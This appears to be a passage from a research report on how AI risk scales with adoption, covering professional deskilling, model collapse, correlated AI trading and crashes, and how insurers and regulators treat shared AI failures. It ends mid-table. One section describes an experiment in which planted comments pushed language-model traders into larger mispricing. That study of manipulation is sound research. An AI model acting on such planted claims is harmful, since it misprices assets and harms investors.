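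Researchers have used the same ban and ordinary outages to study finance. Meng and Chen (2026) cite a study of the Italian ban by Bertomeu and colleagues as causal evidence of dependence on AI. Their own market model, in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, includes the loss of human skill. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news. Outages are a better experiment than a ban because users don't expect them, but heavy demand can cause outages, and demand may be high when trading is unusual for other reasons.

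In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked more directly at lost skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began to use AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

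The study was observational, and lost skill isn't the only possible explanation. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. In the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the patients they examined with AI, below the earlier rate of 28.4 per cent. One would expect AI to raise the rate, so the patients or working conditions had probably changed as well. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much skill, though they may have become less attentive when the AI was off.

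Some skills last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. They could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. A fallback may therefore work in a simple drill and still fail in a real emergency.

None of these studies measures an effect of scale. The Italian ban removed access for everyone in the country, and all the doctors in the Polish study had begun to work with AI. To test whether people cope better when their colleagues still have AI, an employer could switch it off for one programmer in some teams and for the whole team in others. If those who lost it alone did better, the difference would show how much their colleagues' access helped them.

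### Training newcomers

Experienced doctors and pilots learned to work without AI before they began to use it, but newcomers may never learn to. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested how AI affects learners, using nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and pupils with the version that gave hints did 127 per cent better.

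The pupils then took an exam without help. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had no AI, while the group with the hints did about as well as the pupils without AI. Because the assignment was random, this study provides better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study, although it covers only a few practice sessions in one subject.

If trainees at work learn in the same way, wide adoption could eventually make outages worse. A hospital can hire a doctor trained elsewhere as long as other hospitals still teach the unaided method. Once they have all stopped, there is no one with that training to hire and perhaps no one left to teach the method. The experiment also suggests changing how the system teaches, a remedy that becomes more valuable with scale because the developer of a popular system can make the change for all trainees at once.

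### Fewer public answers

People who can't reach a chatbot may turn to what others have written online. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to these sites.

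Posts fell among both experienced and inexperienced users, and the researchers found no large change in the quality of the remaining posts, so the decline was not limited to simple questions. The estimate may be too low, because some Russian and Chinese users reached ChatGPT anyway. It could also be too high, because Stack Overflow had other problems in those months, including disputes over how to treat answers written by AI.

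When someone asks a chatbot a question, other people usually can't find the answer later. The loss to others from one private question is tiny, but it is part of that use's marginal risk. Old answers stay online, so the fallback weakens first for new subjects, such as a programming language released last year. Burtch, Lee and Chen, in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but little change in programming communities on Reddit, where people have stronger social ties.

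### Models that learn from models

Developers train new models largely on text from the internet, and a growing share of that text comes from earlier models. Rare subjects are the first to disappear when models are trained on other models' output. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 texts. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease. If the model then never mentions it, and the next model is trained only on that model's output, the disease is permanently lost from the training data.

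In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next on its output, and so on. Later generations made more and more errors and produced a narrower range of text. When the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original human data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argued that the first experiment was unrealistic, because new text on the internet adds to old text instead of replacing it. To see why this matters, suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of data, and the next batch is centred on that estimate. Sampling error gives the first estimate a variance of v.

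- If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a new error of the same size. After n generations the variance is n·v.
- If the batches accumulate, batch number i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so it adds v/i². The total is v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds v·π²/6, or about 1.64v.

After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times its starting value if new data replaces the old, and 1.63 times if the data accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the same difference occurs in linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data. In their experiments with models of text, images and molecules, replacing the data made later generations worse, while accumulating it prevented the collapse.

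*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, proves, also for a kind of regression, that even one artificial example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. If one thousandth of the data is wrong by a fixed amount, collecting more of the same mixture never removes the resulting error, though that error may be very small. This does not contradict the previous result, because the model only stops getting better, whereas in the first experiment each generation was worse than the last.

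These results make it less likely that AI output will ruin future models, provided that developers keep their archives of human writing. But those archives can't cover later events and technologies, so training data on those subjects will depend on what people still write themselves. If text from chatbots with a billion users replaces some of that writing, an error on a new subject may spread to later models and be harder to check against other sources. The training experiments fix the proportion of artificial data in advance, so they don't show how fast it grows with the number of users. That would depend on how much of the output people publish and how much developers filter out.

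## What does finance show about adoption and market crashes?

In a financial market, anyone who sells lowers the price for everyone else who holds the same asset. Economists have therefore modeled how market losses depend on AI adoption. Their models differ on whether losses grow faster or more slowly than adoption, largely because they use different assumptions about how far a sale moves the price.

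### How one firm's selling harms others

Suppose a fund sells $1 billion of a company's shares and pushes the price down by 2 per cent. The fund gets about 1 per cent less than the starting price on average, which costs it $10 million. If other investors hold $20 billion of the same shares, they lose $400 million on paper, and the fund has no reason to take that loss into account.

A fall in a company's share price need not harm society, since the company is as productive as before and new buyers gain by paying less. It does harm if it leads other holders to sell, banks to cut lending or firms to fail. Automatic selling rules make such chain reactions more likely. Suppose a fund is worth $100 million, aims never to fall below $80 million, and always holds shares worth three times the difference. It starts with $60 million in shares. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, the fund is worth $94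 million and may hold only $42 million in shares. Its shares are still worth $54 million, so it has to sell $12 million of them. That lowers the price again and triggers sales at other funds with the same rule.

Many institutions followed formulas of this kind, called portfolio insurance, in October 1987, when US share prices fell by about a fifth in one day. According to Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, such formulas covered $60 billion to $90 billion, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. In August 2007, funds that chose shares by statistical methods suffered heavy losses because they held similar positions and cut them at the same time, but the market as a whole fell far less than in 1987.

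### Why it pays to leave first

Investors also have a reason to sell before any rule forces them to, because the first to sell gets the best price. In Danielsson and Uthemann's *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), investors hit by a shock choose whether to run (sell) or stay. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who get out exceeds θ, the resilience of the system. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. AI investors who run always get out in time, while humans who run succeed only with probability p.

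The level of resilience below which investors run follows in three steps:

1. If AI investors make up a share μ of the total and everyone runs, the share who get out is m = (1 − μ)p + μ.
2. An undecided investor treats every size of run between 0 and m as equally likely, so the chance of avoiding a crisis is θ/m.
3. Staying is then worth bθ/m − c on average, which is zero when θ = (c/b)·m. Investors run if resilience is lower than that.

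Suppose c/b is 0.4, p is 0.5 and resilience is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A shock then causes a crisis 20 per cent of the time when there are no AI investors and 40 per cent of the time when all investors are AI. Each ten percentage points of AI adoption add two points to the chance of a crisis. The crises that AI adds therefore have a scale elasticity of 1 with respect to adoption, as in the proportional model.

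The formula covers how often crises happen, not how bad they are. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI would also make crises faster and more severe. If so, expected losses would grow faster than adoption. They expect markets to be calmer on ordinary days but to have worse extremes. In their model, more accurate information reduces needless sales when the system is sound but makes a run more complete when it isn't. They do not estimate c, b or p from data, so the model gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

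### Losses that grow faster than adoption

Meng and Chen do put a number on the effect. At the centre of their model is a quantity they call the coupling:

r = φρβ/λ′

- φ is adoption, the share of institutions that trade with AI.
- ρ is the degree to which AI systems share the same errors, from 0 to 1.
- β is the strength of the feedback from a wrong price to the asset's real value. A company whose share price has dropped may find it harder to borrow, for example.
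- λ′ is price impact, or how far an order of a given size moves the price.

The coupling, r, is the fraction of a pricing error that comes back in the next round. The rounds add up to a multiplier of 1/(1 − r), so an r of 0.25 makes tail losses 1.33 times what they would be without AI. Nagaraj and Lee's agents, which escalate when others do, also produce a multiplier, but here r rises with adoption.

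The table assumes that price impact is constant and that r is 0.25 at 70 per cent adoption.

| Adoption | r | Extra tail loss | Extra loss per ten points of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 35% | 0.125 | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| 70% | 0.25 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 0.36 | 55.6% | 5.6% |

The extra loss is r/(1 − r). A 1 per cent rise in adoption raises r by 1 per cent and the extra loss by 1/(1 − r) per cent, so the elasticity of the extra loss equals the multiplier. The elasticity of the whole tail loss, including the part that would have happened without AI, is only r/(1 − r), which is below 1 when r is under one half. The same model can therefore seem to show the risk per unit of adoption either rising or falling, depending on whether that part is counted.

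Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and give a range of 0.15 to 0.35 for r. These values give a multiplier of 1.18 to 1.54, so AI makes tail losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. The elasticity of the extra loss is also 1.18 to 1.54 if price impact is constant.

### How good are the inputs?

The three estimates multiply to 0.118, so r falls in the stated range only if λ′ is between 0.34 and 0.78. If λ′ were 1, the extra loss would be 13 per cent. Price impact usually has units, such as dollars of price change per share traded, but r must be a pure number, so the result also depends on the scale used to count trades.

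Meng and Chen infer the adoption rate of 70 per cent from how similar investment managers' portfolios have become, using the quarterly reports in which large US managers list their shareholdings. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the years to 2022. It is hard to infer 70 per cent adoption from so small a change. Portfolios can also become more alike because index funds grow, or because a few technology companies that everyone owns rise in value. Meng and Chen try to rule out such explanations with statistical controls, and describe the resulting causal evidence as suggestive. But because they use portfolio similarity to measure adoption, it can't also be independent evidence that adoption makes portfolios more similar.

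The other two inputs are also weak. The value of ρ comes from the finding that returns differ 36 per cent less between pairs of AI-using managers than between other pairs. In the model, that fraction equals ρ² if human and AI traders have equally noisy private information, so ρ is 0.60. The estimate of β is based on how long share prices stay above or below estimates of fundamental value. Meng and Chen acknowledge that such gaps may also last because investors are still learning the facts.

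One of their tests does support the idea of shared signals. If AI-using managers all make the same errors, their returns should stay close together in a crisis, whereas the returns of managers who have to repay loans at different speeds should diverge. Differences in returns between AI-using managers were 1.08 times as large in stressed quarters as in calm ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. For other managers, the ratio was 1.41. The sample has few crises, and quarterly reports don't record what anyone did on the day of a crash.

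### Does AI make the market deeper or thinner?

Meng and Chen give a second reason for losses to outpace adoption, which is that AI erodes market depth, the market's ability to absorb orders without a large price change. In their equations, however, the market gets deeper as adoption rises, since price impact, which they define as the inverse of depth, falls. It falls because AI traders who all act alike place orders that dealers can partly predict, so dealers have less to fear from traders who know more than they do.

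The lower price impact raises r only because λ′ is in the denominator of the coupling. In a chain of forced sales, one would expect the opposite, because a smaller price change per sale sets off fewer further sales. Traders may place larger orders when each order moves the price less, but that would not explain the rise in r. The price moves by the size of the order times the impact, and in the economist Albert Kyle's standard model of price impact, which Meng and Chen build on, the two effects cancel out.

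Under Meng and Chen's formula, price impact is about 8 per cent lower at 70 per cent adoption than with no AI, if the AI systems' common error varies as much as the asset's value does. The elasticity of the extra loss with respect to adoption is then about 1.4 to 1.8, or about 1.0 to 1.3 if price impact belongs in the numerator instead. At these values, the feedback multiplier is therefore enough to make extra losses grow about as fast as adoption or faster, but the equations do not support the claim that thinning markets speed up this growth.

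Their simulation does not test that claim either, because it uses a different rule, in which price impact rises with recent volatility. When adoption rose from 10 to 90 per cent and ρ from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst fall in the simulated market went from 13.8 to 39.8 per cent. The worst fall was therefore 2.9 times as large when adoption was nine times as high, but these figures include the whole fall, not only the part that AI added.

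### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli models a different group of traders, AI agents that manage the savings of ordinary clients. The simulated market contains 20 large US companies, and their underlying returns come from blocks of real daily returns between 1990 and 2022. Each day the agents go through the following steps:

1. Form a view on each share. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to one provider's model and part reflects the client.
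2. Choose a portfolio, if the client has opened a conversation. Clients do this more often after large market moves.
3. Apply automatic risk rules. Half of the agents reduce their shareholdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30 per cent halve them after a loss of more than 15 per cent.
4. Trade at once. The combined orders move prices, which can set off the risk rules again.

Kohli based many of the settings on real data. One provider has 80.5 per cent of users, which was its measured share of chatbot use in September 2026. Each year the agents replace about as much of their portfolio as the whole market does, and somewhat more than a typical household does. The agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients they serve.

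The main result is the market fall that AI agents cause in a five-day period so bad that only one in a hundred is worse.

| Share of the market that AI agents manage | Tail loss | Loss per percentage point of share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 5% | 1.41% | 0.28% |
| 15% | 2.16% | 0.14% |

Across all the simulations, the elasticity of tail loss with respect to adoption is 0.47, so total tail loss rises with adoption but the loss per unit of adoption falls. This measure counts only the price change that AI agents cause, so the comparable figure is Meng and Chen's elasticity of 1.18 to 1.54 for extra losses. The individual numbers are rough, since another set of runs at 5 per cent adoption gave a tail loss of 1.95 per cent instead of 1.41 per cent.

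Harm per unit of adoption can rise even when the price effect per unit falls. A 2 per cent drop in prices may hurt hardly anyone, while a 20 per cent drop may bankrupt investors who have borrowed money. If harm grows with the square of the price fall, an elasticity of 0.47 for prices becomes 0.94 for harm. If harm grows with the cube, the elasticity is 1.41, so harm per unit of adoption rises.

Kohli also added AI agents to past crises. With 10 per cent of the market, they would have deepened the 2020 crash, in which these shares fell 39.7 per cent, by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they would have reduced the maximum fall by 1.5 percentage points, because they sold early and began buying again before the market reached the bottom. The effect of adoption therefore depends on the kind of crisis as well as its size.

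### The square root behind the result

The elasticity of 0.47 is close to one half because Kohli assumes that prices move with the square root of the orders waiting to be absorbed. If four times as many agents follow the same rules, they sell four times as much, but the price falls only twice as far, instead of four times as far as it would with linear impact. Feedback makes the fall larger if each decline triggers more sales. In Kohli's theory for linear impact, the total fall is the first fall divided by 1 − κ, where κ is the further fall that each unit of decline sets off. κ is proportional to adoption, so it reaches 1 at a critical share of adoption, where the fall has no limit.

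The next table compares these assumptions. It sets κ to 0.05 per unit of adoption, a value chosen for illustration.

| Adoption | Fall, square-root impact | Fall, linear impact | Fall, linear impact with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 80 |

The loss per unit of adoption falls in the second column, stays constant in the third and rises in the last. The last column has the same form as Meng and Chen's multiplier, so much of the disagreement between the two papers is about price impact.

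When Kohli ran the simulation with linear impact and gave every agent automatic risk rules, tail loss rose from 3.08 per cent at 5 per cent adoption to 10.52 per cent at 20 per cent adoption, an elasticity of about 0.89. This is nearly twice the main result but still below 1, probably because the simulation limits the worst falls. Agents can't trade more than a normal day's volume in any share, and the simulated exchange stops them from pushing the market down further once it has fallen 7 per cent in a day. Feedback was also weak, with an estimated κ of only 0.06.

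There is good evidence for the square-root rule when a single institution carries out a large order in a normal market. A crash is different because the usual buyers may withdraw. Kohli allows for some of this by making price impact rise with volatility. In a further test, buyers withdrew more strongly in bad times, which multiplied the effect of each day's orders by up to two, and tail loss at 5 per cent adoption was 2.47 per cent. When the limit was raised from two to three, one of three simulated markets collapsed. An elasticity measured in markets that don't collapse may therefore be a poor guide to how close they are to collapsing.

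### Different models or different selling rules?

Kohli tested several ways to reduce tail losses at 5 per cent adoption, comparing runs with the same clients and underlying returns.

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | +0.2% |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on AI agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Risk rules with different settings for different clients | −52% |
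| The last three changes together | −63% |

The small increase with ten providers is well within the margin of error of about five percentage points. An agent that likes one company usually buys its shares by selling shares in another, so shared opinions crowd agents into the same companies without making them sell the whole market. The losses of 2007 resemble this crowding. A market-wide fall requires everyone to cut their shareholdings together, which the common risk rules make them do. The crash of 1987 resembles this common selling.

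Meng and Chen reach the opposite conclusion about diversity. In their simulations, a fall in ρ from 0.7 to 0.3, together with the lower adoption that results, reduces the extra tail loss from 52 to 8 per cent. Their market has one asset, so every shared opinion is about the whole market. Kohli's market has 20 assets, and most opinions concern one company relative to another. Which model is closer to reality depends on how often AI systems become pessimistic about all assets at once.

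In Kohli's model, a false signal that made agents too pessimistic for five days lowered the market by 1.05 per cent when it reached only a provider with 80 per cent of agents, by 0.67 per cent when that provider had 40 per cent, and by 0.19 per cent when it had 10 per cent. A diversity of providers therefore limits the damage from a fault in one provider's model. When all providers received the same false signal, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent whether it had one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

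The two models also differ on whether slower trading helps. In Kohli's simulation, it reduces the pressure from large sales. In Meng and Chen's, a speed limit on AI traders made extreme losses worse, because the fast traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. Kohli's rule spreads out each agent's orders, while Meng and Chen's limit can drive away buyers as well as sellers.

### How language models trade

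Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The assumption about how much different models agree comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). Ross, So and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more similar between more capable models. Averaging the decisions of any number of models would still leave about half of this remaining variation.

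Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This is weak evidence, because the seven models form only 21 pairs and about three of those shared a company. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the link with capability is less certain than the usual statistics suggest.

Ross and colleagues then placed language models in a simulated market for one stock, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As models replaced random traders, the price followed the stock's true value more closely. But when every model received eight comments each round claiming that the official estimate of the stock's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, replacing random traders with models led to larger pricing errors. The average error with only language models trading was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

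Average risk therefore depends on how often the shared information is wrong. Suppose a market of AI traders has half the pricing error of a random one when information is accurate, and six times the error when it is false. AI traders increase the average pricing error only if the information is false more than 9 per cent of the time. Even if it is false less often, they make the worst errors larger.

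The test was harsh because the comments told the models to trade on the lower estimate and the market had no well-informed human investors to buy the underpriced share. Price impact was linear, and Ross and colleagues kept the number of traders fixed while changing the proportion that were AI, so the experiment doesn't show what happens as the total amount of AI trading grows.

Other experiments suggest that language models don't always follow the crowd. In the trading experiment that Nagaraj and Lee cite, models ignored their own information and copied other traders (a cascade) in 0 to 9 per cent of their decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for finance professionals. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that different models behaved very differently in a laboratory market with six traders and 50 rounds. Neither result rules out a crash, because traders who never copy each other will still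 sell together if they all receive the same false report.

### What data would decide between the models?

The papers measure different kinds of adoption. Meng and Chen's 70 per cent is the share of institutions that use AI, while Kohli's 1 to 15 per cent is the share of the market's value that AI agents manage. A weakness of the first measure is that it may include institutions that use AI only to summarise reports and leave every trade to a person. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) has the same weakness, because it counts a US bank as an adopter if its official filings mention generative AI. A useful measure would record how much money AI systems can move without a person's approval.

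Researchers would also need the total daily orders of AI-run accounts, which Kohli says do not yet exist at scale. These would show whether AI agents sell together when prices fall, and whether they sell shares across the whole market or only switch between companies. Comparing those orders with price changes on bad days would show whether price impact in a crisis grows with the square root of the amount sold, in proportion to it, or faster. That comparison needs care because the same bad news may cause both the selling and part of the fall.

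The models also make different predictions for the same events. If adoption doubles from 35 to 70 per cent and price impact stays constant, Meng and Chen's formula makes the extra loss 2.3 times as large. Kohli's elasticity implies a 1.4-fold increase for any doubling. If a leading AI provider loses customers to several rivals, Kohli's model predicts less crowding in individual shares but no change in market-wide falls. Meng and Chen's model predicts smaller market-wide falls as well, provided that the rivals' AI models make different errors.

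Such tests will take time. A five-day loss in the worst 1% happens about once every two years, and adoption may change a lot between crises. Outages, which researchers have already used to study trading volume, provide data sooner. Meng and Chen suggest using failures at AI vendors to measure β. Researchers could check whether shares with many AI traders return to fundamental value faster than other shares during an outage. But most outages fall on ordinary days, when AI does little harm according to all of these models.

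## How do insurers and regulators take scale into account?

Insurers have to set prices and regulators have to write rules before anyone knows how fast the harm from AI grows with its use. Most of their methods are based on the size of the worst event or the number of people a system reaches, and few measure risk per use.

### Why a shared cause is expensive to insure

An insurer must be able to pay its claims even in a bad year. EU law requires it to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million claim, and its investors want an 8 per cent return on their capital. The claims are either independent or all caused by one shared fault.

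| | Independent claims | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | 100 | 100 |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | about 127 | 10,000 |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $27 million | $9.9 billion |
| Expected claims cost per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly cost of capital per policy | about $220 | about $79,000 |

The shared fault makes a policy almost nine times as expensive, although expected harm is the same. A high price for AI insurance is therefore weak evidence that risk per use is rising. When claims are independent, selling more policies brings the capital cost per policy close to zero. With a shared fault, that cost stays at $79,000, and an insurer that sells ten times as many policies needs ten times as much capital, which it may be unable to raise.

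The 1-in-200 rule can also miss losses with a yearly chance below 0.5 per cent. If the shared fault had a yearly chance of 0.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the insurer would need no capital for it under the rule, but expected shortfall over the worst 0.5 per cent of years would be $8 billion.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses are independent and that the largest possible loss is limited. The paper compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identifies dependence on a few foundation models as the clearest new problem for insurers.

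### A thousand losses or ten thousand?

Insurers fear that one AI failure could cause many losses at once. The best-known statement of this fear is from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon. In Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, he says that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure at an AI supplier that causes a thousand losses at once. *AI is too risky to insure* (2025), a TechCrunch story, gives the number as 10,000 instead.

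The remark first appeared in November 2025 in the Financial Times article *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* gives the number as "1,000 or 10,000", so Kalinich probably mentioned both and the other two outlets each kept one.

Neither number is an estimate. The total amount claimed matters more than the number of claims. Ten thousand claims of $40,000 each would total $400 million, which Kalinich says insurers could pay, while the same number of claims at $400 million each would total $4 trillion.

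### How insurers estimate accumulation

Insurers call the total they might owe after a single event accumulation. Past claims give little guidance on how large that total could be for AI. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes losses as still lagging behind adoption. If that continued, it would suggest a scale elasticity below 1, but liability claims can take years to reach a court, and a few years with low losses don't rule out a rare failure that affects many policyholders at once.

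Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, points out that insurers began to cover cyberattacks before they had a long record of claims, by working through scenarios. A simple version for AI has four steps:

1. Find out which clients depend on the same model, directly or through other suppliers. Suppose 1,200 of an insurer's 2,000 business clients do.
2. Describe a failure, such as a faulty update that gives customers wrong prices for a day, and estimate how many of those clients would make a claim. At 25 per cent, that is 300.
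3. Estimate the loss per claim and apply the policy's limit. If each client loses $3 million and the limit is $2 million, the insurer owes $600 million.
4. Compare the total with what the insurer can afford. If that is $300 million, it can halve the limit, insure fewer users of that model or pay a reinsurer (an insurer of insurers) to take part of the loss.

In this calculation, the total loss doubles if the model's share of clients doubles. The loss per affected client stays the same, so the scenario measures the size of an event without assuming that each use has become more dangerous. The insurer can calculate the total without a probability, but would need one to set a price.

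It is hard for an insurer to list all the clients that use the same AI model. A report by Lockton Re and Armilla, quoted in Asia Insurance Review, advises underwriters to look for models that their clients share, and warns that rapid updates keep changing the systems. For earthquakes and floods, insurers can use maps to avoid covering too many houses in one valley. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* explains that a flaw in a popular model is not confined to one area and can cause losses in many industries and countries.

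A single fault in a model can also lead to claims against one insurer under several kinds of policy. Leung and colleagues use the term "silent-AI exposure" for AI losses that fall under policies written without AI in mind. A lawyer who cites a case the model invented may claim on professional liability cover, while a company that used the same model in hiring may claim on its employment liability cover. Insurers met a similar problem after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when policyholders made claims under policies that did not mention cyberattacks.

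Policy limits control accumulation only if it is clear what counts as one claim. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, note that an insurer might treat repeated errors by one AI tool as a single claim, with one limit and one deductible (the part the client pays), or as many claims, each with its own. If a chatbot gives 500 customers the same bad advice under a policy with a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per claim, the insurer might apply those amounts once or 500 times.

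| Loss per customer | Insurer pays if this is one claim | Insurer pays if these are 500 claims |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1 million | nothing |
| $100,000 | $1 million | $37.5 million |

An insurer can avoid the $37.5 million by adding a yearly limit on all AI claims together, which Zhu recommends.

### Exclusions and new cover

Tom's Hardware reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, however small its part in a product. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has also produced exclusions for generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

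Chubb reportedly took a narrower approach, agreeing to cover some AI incidents but not events that could affect many clients at once. Suppose a retailer's chatbot promises refunds that the retailer doesn't owe. The policy might pay if the mistake came from the retailer's own instructions, but might not if it came from a model that hundreds of retailers use, even though the retailer's loss is the same. Companies that use a very popular model may therefore get less protection from the same policy, and companies that use AI still bear the largest losses. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* tells clients that AI makes insured losses more severe and more correlated, partly because of dependence on outside suppliers.

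Other companies have started to sell AI cover. Leung and colleagues list 14 products and policy extensions, including liability cover that Armilla launched with backing from Lloyd's of London in April 2025. Munich Re has insured customers since 2018 against models that become less accurate as conditions change. Some of the new cover is small. For example, QBE's extension for fines under the EU's AI Act pays at most 2.5 per cent of the policy's limit. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, so their list may overstate what a client could collect.

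Reuters found that by August 2026, the insurers QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, and adding few exclusions.

Exclusions may also weaken prevention. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags because safer cars meant fewer claims. An insurer that excludes widespread AI failures from its coverage doesn't save money when someone prevents one.

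Governments could cover some of the losses that insurers exclude. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US Congress prepare a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 nuclear liability law. Under that law, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators share the cost of a larger accident up to a fixed amount. A similar scheme for AI could make developers pay for some of the marginal risk they now impose on others, but only if each developer's contribution rose with the losses its systems could cause.

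### The Zurich and St. Gallen study

On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, based on 36 interviews with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists from July to September. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the study distinguishes concentration, where many companies depend on one supplier, from correlation, where different systems fail alike because they share data, design or ways of reaching decisions. An outage reveals concentration within minutes, but correlation may become visible only through similar complaints and lawsuits at unrelated companies.

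The study sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread:

- limited losses with clear causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover
- losses with identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once
- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable
- systemic risks whose causes and scale nobody can determine in advance.

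A manageable risk can become unmanageable as adoption grows. An error in an invoicing program causes limited losses while three companies use it, but can hit many companies at once when thousands do, even if the program fails no more often per invoice. One proposal is to treat higher premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. These signs are ambiguous, because premiums also rise when insurers have lost money elsewhere.

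Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study records expert opinion, and almost three quarters of the experts work for one insurer. The measured error correlations between language models are stronger evidence that different suppliers' systems can fail together.

Zurich sells insurance and Aon arranges it, so both gain when customers worry about AI. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* argues that adoption slows when companies can't pass on their risks, and Reinsurance News reports that Aon has asked lawmakers to support new kinds of insurance. In November 2026, Aon warned again about failures at large technology companies (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). An insurer's decision to exclude AI risks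 from its cover is better evidence of concern than a warning, because the insurer gives up some business, though it may only mean that the insurer can't yet tell what courts will decide.

### F-N curves

Safety regulators for chemical plants and dams treat large accidents more explicitly, using F-N curves. An F-N curve shows, for each number of deaths N, the expected number of accidents per year (F) that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and a plant or dam passes if its whole curve lies below the limit.

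The slope of the limit determines how much extra weight large accidents get. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants tolerates accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and accidents with a hundred or more once in ten million years. As a formula,

F(N) ≤ 0.001/N².

Some risk criteria require an accident ten times larger to be a hundred times rarer. British practice is less strict. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive called a single accident with 50 or more deaths intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often extend that limit to accidents of other sizes by assuming that an accident ten times larger must be only ten times rarer.

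The same limits can apply to an AI system in which a shared failure harms a fixed fraction of users. The table shows what happens when the number of users grows tenfold and the system stays exactly at the limit.

| Limit | Permitted chance of the failure | Expected total harm | Risk per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance at any size | unchanged | 10 times | unchanged |
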